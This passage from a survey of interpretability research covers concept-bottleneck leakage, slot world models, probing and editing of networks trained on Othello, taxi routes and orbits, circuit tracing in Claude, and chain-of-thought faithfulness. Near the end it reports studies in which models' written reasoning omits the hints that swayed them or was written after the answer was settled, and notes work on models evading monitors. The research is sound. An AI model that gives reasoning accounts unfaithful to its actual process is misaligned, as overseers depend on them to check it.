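However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that separate training does not prevent leakage. They used pictures of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, and chose "is a four" and "is a five" as the concepts. Both concepts are false for every picture, so their correct values cannot help tell odd digits from even ones. The second stage still classified 69 percent of digits correctly as odd or even, against 50 percent for guessing, although the first stage had learned nothing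 about odd and even. The first stage's outputs varied slightly from picture to picture, and these variations tracked the main way in which the pictures differed, which alone is enough to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time.

In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, and the model had labelled units for only two of them. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two properties gives a score of 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the model scored 0.999. Each labelled unit also predicted the missing property, with a score of about 0.75. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a spare unit for the missing property, but it didn't reliably learn that property. They also tried forcing units to be uncorrelated, in an experiment on digits, but that didn't work either, because uncorrelated numbers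 can still depend on each other.

### The right value from the wrong part of the bird

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often depend on similar regions. In one photograph of a sparrow, the concepts that did so included brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head.

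These findings may be due more to the photographs than to the method. In this collection, all training pictures of a species carry the same concept values, so a model can get "wing pattern" right by recognizing the species from any part of the bird. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns that concept bottlenecks should be tested on data that labels each picture separately before anyone concludes that they can't learn the right features. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

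Even so, the maps show a weakness in the prediction test. A value that depends on the whole bird may be right for every familiar species but wrong for a bird with unusual wings. The test therefore needs unfamiliar cases, as it did for the robot's representation of a fragile cup.

### Two models with perfect scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared pairs of models with nearly identical scores. In one pair, which classified computer-generated pictures of shapes, both models got every concept and every final answer right. Parisini and colleagues then replaced all the concept values with the true ones. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a second stage trained on the true concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short of that.

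The correction test can also miss leakage. An ordinary bottleneck must be leaking if correcting its concepts makes its answers worse, but it may still be leaking if they improve. Parisini and colleagues therefore also measured how much more each value reveals about the answer than the true concept does. On their scale from 0 to 1, the raven's wing colour would score 1. Across eight datasets, models with higher scores lost more accuracy when given the true concepts, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

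Leakage also grew when the list of concepts left out something the task needed. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so training may encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. They advise first checking whether the true concepts are enough for the task. If they aren't, and nobody can supply more, the designers should abandon the concept-based approach for those data.

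### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to round the scores to yes or no before the second stage receives them. Then 0.73 and 0.91 both become 1, and ravens and crows look the same again. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage if the two stages learn separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the pictures.

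*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a remedy that keeps the decimals. A small extra network predicts each unit's value from the true concept alone, and training penalizes the unit for differing from that prediction. For both birds, the extra network would receive only the label "black wings", so it would make the same prediction, and the penalty would push 0.73 and 0.91 towards the same number.

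Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, returns to yes-or-no values but makes corrections more useful. The model learns typical combinations of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body", and estimates which combination a photograph shows. When someone corrects one concept, it multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of the corrected value under that combination. Suppose two combinations are equally likely, and that black crowns and black throats each have a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Once a person confirms that the crown is black, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises from 0.5 to

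0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

On the bird photographs, this model identified 72 percent of species without help and 97 percent after five corrections. An ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck, in which each correction affects only one concept, reached 77 percent after five corrections.

In Pearl's terms, this update treats the new value as something seen rather than something done. In one of Park's examples, people who wear earrings are more likely to wear a necklace, because both are typical of dressing up. If the model overlooked the earrings, correcting it should raise its estimated probability of a necklace, but putting earrings on someone doesn't cause them to wear a necklace. A person who edits a concept on a screen could mean either to correct the model's mistake or to change the case itself.

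In an unusually direct test for leakage, Park also shuffled the concept labels among the training photographs and retrained the models. The labels no longer described their photographs, so a model that classifies by its concepts should do no better than guessing, which is right 1 percent of the time with 100 categories. Park's model and the ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck both scored 1 percent, but a "label-free" model scored 65 percent, the same as with the correct labels.

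In label-free models, a language model writes the list of concepts and a second model, which matches pictures with text, scores them, so nobody has to label photographs by hand. The model Park tested had 892 concepts with a decimal value for each, which leaves plenty of room for other information. To run the test, Park had to switch off a filter that would normally have discarded the scrambled concepts. The result therefore shows how much information such values can carry, but it doesn't show that anyone would use a model with scrambled labels. Even with correct labels, though, the label-free model became less accurate as Park replaced its values with the supposedly true ones.

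### An argument for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that efforts to remove leakage have gone too far. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. A leak-free model with only 22 concepts identified 48 percent of the birds, while a model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled units identified 73 percent.

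The larger model also stayed correctable, because its training included an extra penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts had their true values. It predicted the concepts about as well as the leak-free model and used them in a similar way. On average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models. Two leak-free models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while the larger model trained without the extra penalty shared 2.0 with the leak-free model.

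These results are good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. The effect depends largely on where the extra information is stored. In the biopsy example, it is part of the value for tumour grade, so correcting that value can destroy it, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's model can keep it in separate units that corrections don't change. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly accepts that extra information about the answer can be useful if designers control it, but holds that a concept's value should never carry information about other concepts.

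Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a leak-free model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either, but that seems too strong. If the second stage receives only 22 yes-or-no values, those values and the rule that combines them fully explain its choice of species, even when the choice is wrong. In the model with 500 unlabelled units, a person can read only part of the reason and can't tell how large that part is for a particular bird. A birdwatcher might accept that for the extra accuracy, but an investigator who needs to know why a system made a particular mistake has more reason to object.

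### One code across 32 slots

Unlike concept bottlenecks, slot models don't start with labels. Each slot is only expected to hold one object, and training can also produce slots that don't. In *HCLSM*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) trained a world model with 32 slots on 206 recordings of a robot pushing a T-shaped block towards a target. When they trained it to predict from the start, it spread one code for the whole scene across all 32 slots instead of giving each object its own, because such a code is easier to predict than separate objects.

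To address this, they trained the model in two stages. For the first 20,000 of 50,000 steps, the model learned only to reconstruct the picture, in the form of features from a vision network. Each slot had to reconstruct part of the picture by itself, and the slots competed for every position, which rewards a slot for specializing in one region. They then added prediction to the training and continued reconstruction at a lower weight.

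The remedy partly worked. Different slots now covered different regions, which hadn't happened in earlier runs. But all 32 slots stayed active for a scene of three objects, and each object was still split across about ten of them. To move the block in the model's state, a person would have to find all of its slots and change them consistently. Training broke down with only eight slots. The model's explicit causal graph, meant to record which objects affect which, ended up with no arrows.

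The prediction error was four times as large with readable variables (0.008 with staged training, compared with 0.002 without the reconstruction step). According to Klindt and colleagues' theorem, such variables may not help a planner. But the experiment used one small dataset and only two of the four training runs finished, so a better design might well avoid most of the added error.

### Hiding whole objects

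Clean slots don't guarantee that a model learns how objects affect one another. Most objects in a video keep doing what they were doing, so a model can predict well by continuing each object's track separately. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) blocks this shortcut by hiding whole objects during training. The model sees a hidden object only in the first frame and has to fill in the rest of its track, as well as predict what comes next. Suppose a red ball rolls into a blue one and stops. If the model can't see the red ball after the first frame, the blue ball's sudden movement is its best clue to what happened to the red ball.

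Nam and colleagues tested this on videos of colliding objects, using a separate network to answer questions from the predicted tracks. On questions about what would have happened under different circumstances, accuracy rose from 47.7 percent with no slots hidden to 68.8 percent with four of seven hidden. The gain depended on which network divided the video into slots. With a second such network, hiding two slots raised accuracy from 41.1 to 60.2 percent, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1 percent. An earlier object-based model reached 56.1 percent with the second network.

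The method also made planning faster. On a block-pushing task like the one in *HCLSM*, Causal-JEPA succeeded in 88.7 percent of attempts, while the slot model without hiding succeeded in 76 percent. A model that divides the picture into 196 patches succeeded in 91.3 percent, but it used 75,264 numbers to describe each moment, compared with 768 for Causal-JEPA, and took more than eight times as long to plan.

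McDermott's objection to wishful names applies to "causal" here, but Nam and colleagues largely anticipate it by saying that the word refers to stable predictive dependencies, not to causes the method has identified. A model trained this way could still rely on the rattling saucer when it can't see the cup.

The slots are only partly readable because each is a list of 128 unnamed numbers. The region a slot covers may show that it belongs to the T-shaped block, but the training does not separate the block's position from its angle. The slot therefore has the same problem as one that mixes a cup's position with its colour.

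### Which studies apply which test

| Study | Prediction | Correction | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margeloiu and colleagues | Saliency maps | None | One concept against its true value |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | Each unit against its own concept | None | Odd and even digits; the missing property |
| Parisini and colleagues | Concept accuracy | True values put in | Extra information about the answer and other concepts |
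| Espinosa Zarlenga | Concept scores | True values put in | Accuracy above that of a leak-free model |
| Park | Concept accuracy | True values put in | Shuffled labels |
| Jaber and Jaber | Region each slot covers | None | None |
| Nam and colleagues | None for single slots | None | None |

The correction tests in the table all put in true values and check whether the answers improve. This is less demanding than testing whether a concept matches its name. If someone tells a model that a raven's wings are red, the model should move towards red-winged species and leave its estimate of the beak unchanged. Higher accuracy on real photographs doesn't show that it would.

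Slots don't come with labels, so a researcher would first have to supply them, for example by training a probe to estimate the block's position from the 128 numbers. The researcher could then change those numbers so that the probe's estimate moves to the left, and check whether the robot reaches further left. Neither slot study tried this, so their results show that slots can help a machine predict and plan, but not that a person could use slots to correct the machine.

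## Experiments on models trained without built-in objects or rules

Researchers have also used probes to read a fact and then edited it in networks without slots or labels, which is the same test. The results bear directly on the argument for built-in objects, because that argument assumes people can't read what an ordinary network has learned. The theorems about capable agents give some reason to expect a world model inside such networks, but they don't show whether people could read it.

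### What a successful probe shows

The simplest probe is linear. If h is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at one layer, the probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where ŷ is the probe's guess, W and b are numbers that its training adjusts, and g turns the result into probabilities. To read "fragile" from a kitchen robot, a researcher would record the robot's activity for a few thousand cups, tell the probe which ones were fragile, and test it on other cups. The robot's own network stays fixed throughout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, points out that a successful probe doesn't show that the network depends on the information. Some of it may be left over from earlier processing.

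Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and it did no better on a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the same type of network started with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 61 percent.

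A probe can also miss information that affects the network's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count up to ten shapes on a grid, which it did without mistakes. They ran it on a picture of two shapes and on a picture of only one of them, then copied the activity for the shared shape from the first run to the second. Copying it in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a probe could read the count only poorly from that part of the network. In the last layers, a probe read the count from the same part with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying the activity no longer changed the answer. Because copying moves everything in that part of the network at once, it can show that something there affects the answer but can't identify what it is.

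### An Othello board in unexpected terms

The best-known use of both methods together began with *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small network, built like a language model, on 20 million games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The network's only input was lists of moves, such as "E3", from which it learned to predict a legal next move. Its training data did not include the rules or any description of the board. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It did almost as well after training on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not simply memorized games.

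Li and colleagues then tried to read from the network whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, little better than on an untrained network. A more powerful, nonlinear probe got only 1.7 percent wrong. Such a probe might work out the board by itself instead of finding it in the network, but the same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network, so it must have relied mostly on what the network learned in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

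In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler code by using a linear probe to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. This probe was right for 99.6 percent of squares, while a linear probe for black and white reached 75 percent.

Algebra explains the difference. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc then has (m, t) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc has (−1, 1) or (1, −1). A linear probe computes am + bt + c, which must be positive for both kinds of black disc and negative for both kinds of white disc. The two values for black discs add up to 2c, so c must be positive, but the two values for white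 discs also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. So no linear probe can separate the colours, even though m and t together determine them. Such a probe can still recognize empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a whole game. If it guesses the colour of the rest, it will be right about 75 percent of the time.

So the network had learned a concept that any player would understand, but not the one researchers first tried to read. A probe may therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong description, even if the network has learned the relevant information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can read it. There are only a few sensible ways to describe an Othello square. There are many more ways to describe a kitchen, and researchers cannot be sure that the right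 one is among those they try.

Both groups also edited the board inside the network. Nanda and colleagues did it by simple addition,

x′ = x + αd,

where x is the network's activity, d is the direction that the probe reads as "mine" for a particular square, and α sets the strength of the edit. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every move it wrongly included or left out. There were 0.10 errors per board after the edit, while the network's original predictions would have had 2.7. Li and colleagues had reached 0.12 with a more complicated edit. Their edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.6.

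These edits put in a false value, unlike the corrections in the concept bottleneck studies, and the network chose moves as if that value were true. The score covers all the legal moves, so unwanted effects elsewhere on the board would have counted as errors.

From about the middle of the game, however, the network often had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a shortcut when the board is nearly full, such as checking what surrounds an empty square. Editing the board still worked late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

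### A street map that wasn't there, or was

A network can choose legal moves without knowing much about its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect 4. On a board with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, a program that drops discs at random without keeping track of anything would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

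Vafa and colleagues proposed a harder test and tried it on networks that gave directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "south-east". One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after the street lengths had been randomly changed, and a third from random walks. None of the networks was given the true map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. All three almost always chose a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time.

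The harder test produces two scores. Two rides at the same corner with the same destination have the same legal continuations, and the compression score measures how well a network's output reflects this. When two rides are in different situations, some continuations are legal for one but not the other, and the distinction score measures how many of these the network identifies. Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing their chosen turn with the legal turn they rated lowest.

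| Network trained on | Probe reads current intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid rides with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Even the third network completed only 51 percent of rides when detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. The third network's map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. They also drew a map from correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate as the network's own, and it was much closer to the real map. They concluded that the network was not simply following an accurate map and making random mistakes.

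In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside that third network and came to the opposite conclusion. They averaged its activity at each intersection to get a direction for that intersection, much like the "mine" direction for an Othello square. With these directions, they could read 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy.

In one set of 200 tests, the taxi was one turn from its destination, and they replaced the network's code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. The network chose the right turn for the new position 93 percent of the time. It chose that turn 8 percent of the time when they used random intersections instead, and never without an edit. To check whether the network had learned the streets, they put in the code for an intersection, gave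 the network a turn, and looked at which intersection's code grew most. For 77 percent of streets, this was the correct next intersection. The network also had a "compass" that represented the direction of the destination. Removing it left the network's turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

The network's driving directions implied such a strange map because its codes for different intersections overlap. It packs 4,516 intersections mostly into 244 dimensions. The direction that encodes an intersection is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour, and the cosine of 48 degrees is 0.67, so a strong signal for one intersection also looks like a signal about two thirds as strong for its neighbour. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in the training data, the signal for the true position weakens and the network can mistake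 one intersection for another. It then makes a turn that may be legal at the mistaken intersection but impossible where the taxi is. Random mistakes, like those Vafa and colleagues added to correct directions, don't have this pattern.

Beckmann and colleagues tested the explanation by strengthening the code for the true position after every turn. The share of rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success in their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent. People would want to make this kind of correction in a readable machine, and they could predict its effect from what they had read. However, more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, and the researchers had to know the taxi's true position to make the correction.

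The reply also doesn't answer the criticism of the other two networks. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy. The 91 percent in the table is an average over positions on rides, so a few busy intersections can raise it. So networks with the same general design, trained on different rides in the same city, learned a nearly complete map in one case and a very poor one in another. Their ability to choose legal turns didn't show which had the better map, but the compression score did at least rank them correctly.

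### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why. The sun pulls each planet with a force proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r², where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this force law.

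Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is perfect). They then tested the network without examining its internals, by giving it small amounts of data about new quantities and studying how it generalized. A network that relies on masses, positions and velocities should make similar predictions for two planets when those quantities are similar. This network's predictions often differed for such planets, and were often similar for planets in different states.

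The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force itself, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five sets of solar systems and got five formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)). Doubling a planet's distance from the sun should cut the force to a quarter, but in this formula it has no effect. The same program found the right law when it was given predictions from a system that had the true masses and positions. However, the wrong formulas describe the model's bad predictions and are not rules found inside the model.

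*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network's codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones, and it never fully learned which bins were close together. A linear probe could recover a coordinate from the code for its bin with an R² of only 0.86, which is too rough for a law that depends on distance.

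Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. The networks still didn't find the force as long as they could see the last 100 positions. But probes could read the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. These networks had learned Kepler's description. To get Newton's, Liu and colleagues let a network see only the last two positions. Two are enough in principle, because over a short time Δt

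r<sub>next</sub> ≈ 2r<sub>now</sub> − r<sub>before</sub> + aΔt²,

where r now stands for the planet's position relative to the sun and the acceleration a follows from the present position by Newton's law. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse by its shape alone. In this network, probes could read the force with an R² of 0.999, compared with about 0.9 in the network that saw 100 positions.

As in Othello, the first researchers looked for one human description, and what the network learned may have been closer to another. The difference matters more here because the two descriptions support different conclusions. Kepler's ellipses predict where an undisturbed planet will go, but not what would happen if a passing star pulled on it. Like the rattling saucer, they stop being reliable after an intervention. The networks that learned ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training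 for accuracy alone did not favor the causal law.

Liu and colleagues used probes but did not edit the force or the ellipse to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so their evidence is weaker than that from Othello. They also acknowledge that a probe finds only what somebody thinks to look for. They could look for Kepler's and Newton's quantities because those were already known.

### Physics in video models

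Video models learn from images of moving objects, so they are a closer match for a kitchen robot than a network trained on lists of moves. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that such models don't represent physics the way a physics engine does, with a few reusable variables for each object. Information about motion was easiest to read in the middle layers, but a ball's direction of motion was spread over tens of separate components, and changing it required edits in dozens of dimensions. The model also kept direction of motion almost entirely separate from the information it used to classify scenes as physically plausible, whereas a physics engine would use the same variables for both.

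AXIOM, by comparison, stores a ball's velocity in two numbers. A person can read these directly, but would need a program to find and edit a direction in the video model. The edit may work, since *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) reports that other researchers have used probes to steer video models' plausibility judgements and to change the predictions of learned simulators. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) makes such edits while the model is running, without retraining it.

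A model can have an editable direction and still get the physics wrong. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) therefore examines whether changes in a model's internal state match changes in the real environment, not only whether its predicted pictures look accurate. It also cites work in which high-fidelity video models violated basic physical principles. If the internal state misrepresents how cups fall, a person who reads it correctly will learn about the model's mistake, which is useful, but won't learn how cups actually fall.

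### Tracing a language model's steps

To use a probe, researchers must first decide what to look for. With circuit tracing, which Anthropic developed for language models, they start with a particular answer and look for the steps that led to it. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in many unrelated concepts, so *Circuit Tracing* describes how to train a more readable replacement for part of the model. The replacement has a very large number of "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers label them by reading the passages of text that activate them. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others.

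Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, with 30 million features. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A more direct path from the question to the answer ran alongside these two steps.

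The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by editing the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". These edits resemble the Othello ones, except that the researchers had not set up the method to look for U.S. states.

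They also found that the model can plan ahead. When it had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the line began. Suppressing those features changed how the line was likely to end. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method sometimes misses it.

### How much does tracing explain?

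A sceptic could cite Anthropic's own results. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. People pruned the graphs, grouped the features and chose the labels. The first version of the method also did not explain the model's attention, which moves information between words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention too.

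There are also doubts about features. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites an evaluation in which features from sparse autoencoders, a popular method, did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) warns that even when a probe direction affects behavior, the readable features most closely aligned with it may not be the ones that carry the effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work on predicting which features will change the model's behavior when altered, which evidently can't be determined from their labels alone.

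Finally, a correct circuit can still be unreadable. *ADAG* (2026) notes that much interpretive work remains after researchers have found and verified a circuit, and proposes to automate that work. One language model suggests a description for each group of features, and another tests the description by using it to predict when the features will be active. Researchers could then study many more cases, but readers would be relying on one language model's account of another.

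Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, which is useful if it leads to discoveries, even though it can't show everything. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works, and they chose their labels before measuring the effects of their edits. Beckmann and colleagues reply more generally that behavior alone often can't show what went wrong. The taxi network could have given bad directions because its map was wrong or because it lost track of its position on an accurate map, and researchers could tell which only by looking inside the network.

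These replies defend the research convincingly, and it is now hard to maintain that networks without built-in structure are simply opaque. But someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer needs an explanation for that answer, and a method that works for one prompt in four usually won't provide it. Large language models have nothing comparable to PoE-World, where a simple program could list the rules behind every prediction, although the list might be long.

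### Written reasoning as a shared medium

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text is reliable, it may be a better common medium than objects and forces, because anyone can read it and it can describe debts and promises as easily as cups. Ramstead and colleagues doubt people's reports about themselves, which is a reason to check whether the models' written reasoning is reliable.

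*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it correctly predicts, within some tolerance, what will happen when somebody intervenes on the things it mentions. By this standard the paper rejects written reasoning altogether, arguing that the text is not coupled to the computation. That goes too far as a general claim, because a model takes its own earlier words as input when it produces the next ones, so the text can influence the answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

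Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning includes the cause of its answer by adding a hint to the question. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, then answer them again with a note suggesting a different answer to each. If it switches to the suggested answer 40 times and mentions the note in its reasoning in 10 of those cases, the model has disclosed the cause of the switch 25 percent of the time.

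*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several results of this kind. One group tested three models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and found them substantially more faithful than similar models without that training. But the group used only one set of questions and one type of hint, which tests whether a model goes along with a suggestion. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful hints less than 2 percent of the time. Testing only harmful hints would have made the model seem very open about its influences. The result for helpful hints is harder to interpret, though, because the model might have solved some of those puzzles without them.

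Such percentages also depend on how a person or program decides whether a passage mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of how much the measured rate depends on the classifier used. The paper itself examines how a model's working and its final answer can differ in faithfulness. A user who sees only the final answer may not learn about an influence that the working mentions.

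Circuit tracing can sometimes show directly that a model's account of its reasoning is false. A reader's comment on Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a mathematical example in which Claude first settled on the result of a calculation and then found steps that led to it, so the steps were not how it reached the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes to look for such cases systematically by tracing a circuit for selected sentences of the reasoning and comparing it with the content of those sentences. The accuracy of the tracing limits the accuracy of this comparison.

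Some researchers think the hint experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. The evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in this sense. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues for the view in its title, but cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and another reporting that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning. The last point is probably the most important in practice, because although a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, a model that needs to write out the steps of a long calculation to get it right is likely to have used those steps.

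People can check this without looking inside the model. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then let the model finish. Someone could change "the cup is china" to "the cup is steel" halfway through the kitchen robot's reasoning and see whether the robot still refuses to put the cup on a high shelf. If it does, the sentence may have had nothing to do with the refusal, or the robot may have looked at the cup again and noticed the mistake.

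## Comparisons of human and machine concepts

To edit a concept inside a network, researchers first have to decide which concept to look for, such as "mine" on an Othello board. Psychologists can study concepts without naming any in advance by showing people three things at a time and asking which is the odd one out. Machines can answer the same question, so researchers can compare how people and machines group things. They use the term "representational alignment" for how closely two systems agree about which things are similar.

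### Three pictures at a time

If the pictures show a lion, an orange and a tennis ball, many people would pick the lion as the odd one out because the other two are round. If a banana replaced the lion, many would pick the ball because the other two are food. A single choice reveals little, but choices made when the orange is shown with hundreds of different objects reveal which of its properties matter to people.

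Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) used such choices to study 1,854 kinds of object in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. The objects come from THINGS, a collection of photographs that most later studies also use. So far, 12,340 people have made 4.7 million choices about them, covering less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025) note in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that different people give the same answer to a random triplet only about two thirds of the time, so nobody should expect a model to predict individual answers much better than that.

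A program turns the choices into dimensions by working backwards. It gives every object a list of numbers, random at first, and adjusts them to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For three objects and three dimensions, the result might look like this:

| Object | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tennis ball | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

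To get the similarity of two objects, the program multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds up the products. The orange and the ball score 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and both pairs that include the lion score 0. The chance that someone picks the lion depends on how similar the other two are:

p(lion) = e<sup>1.5</sup> / (e<sup>1.5</sup> + e<sup>0</sup> + e<sup>0</sup>) = 4.48 / 6.48 = 0.69.

After fitting the numbers, researchers name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. Here they would probably call the dimensions "animal", "round" and "food".

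The choices alone don't determine these dimensions, because rotating the axes leaves every similarity unchanged, just as it left the statistics of the cup's position and redness unchanged. The usual remedy is to forbid negative numbers and favour zeros. Mixing "animal" and "round" by a 45-degree rotation would make one of the ball's new numbers (0 − 1.5)/√2 = −1.06, which isn't allowed. Favouring zeros amounts to assuming that each object has only a few notable properties.

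*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions derived from human choices. Many are easy to recognize, such as "animal-related", "circular or round", "red" and "weapon-related or danger-related". A few are less clear, such as "coarse pattern or many things". In the 2019 study, dimensions of this kind also predicted how people sort objects into categories and how typical they consider an object to be of its category, so the dimensions seem to capture more than how people approach a single task.

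### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

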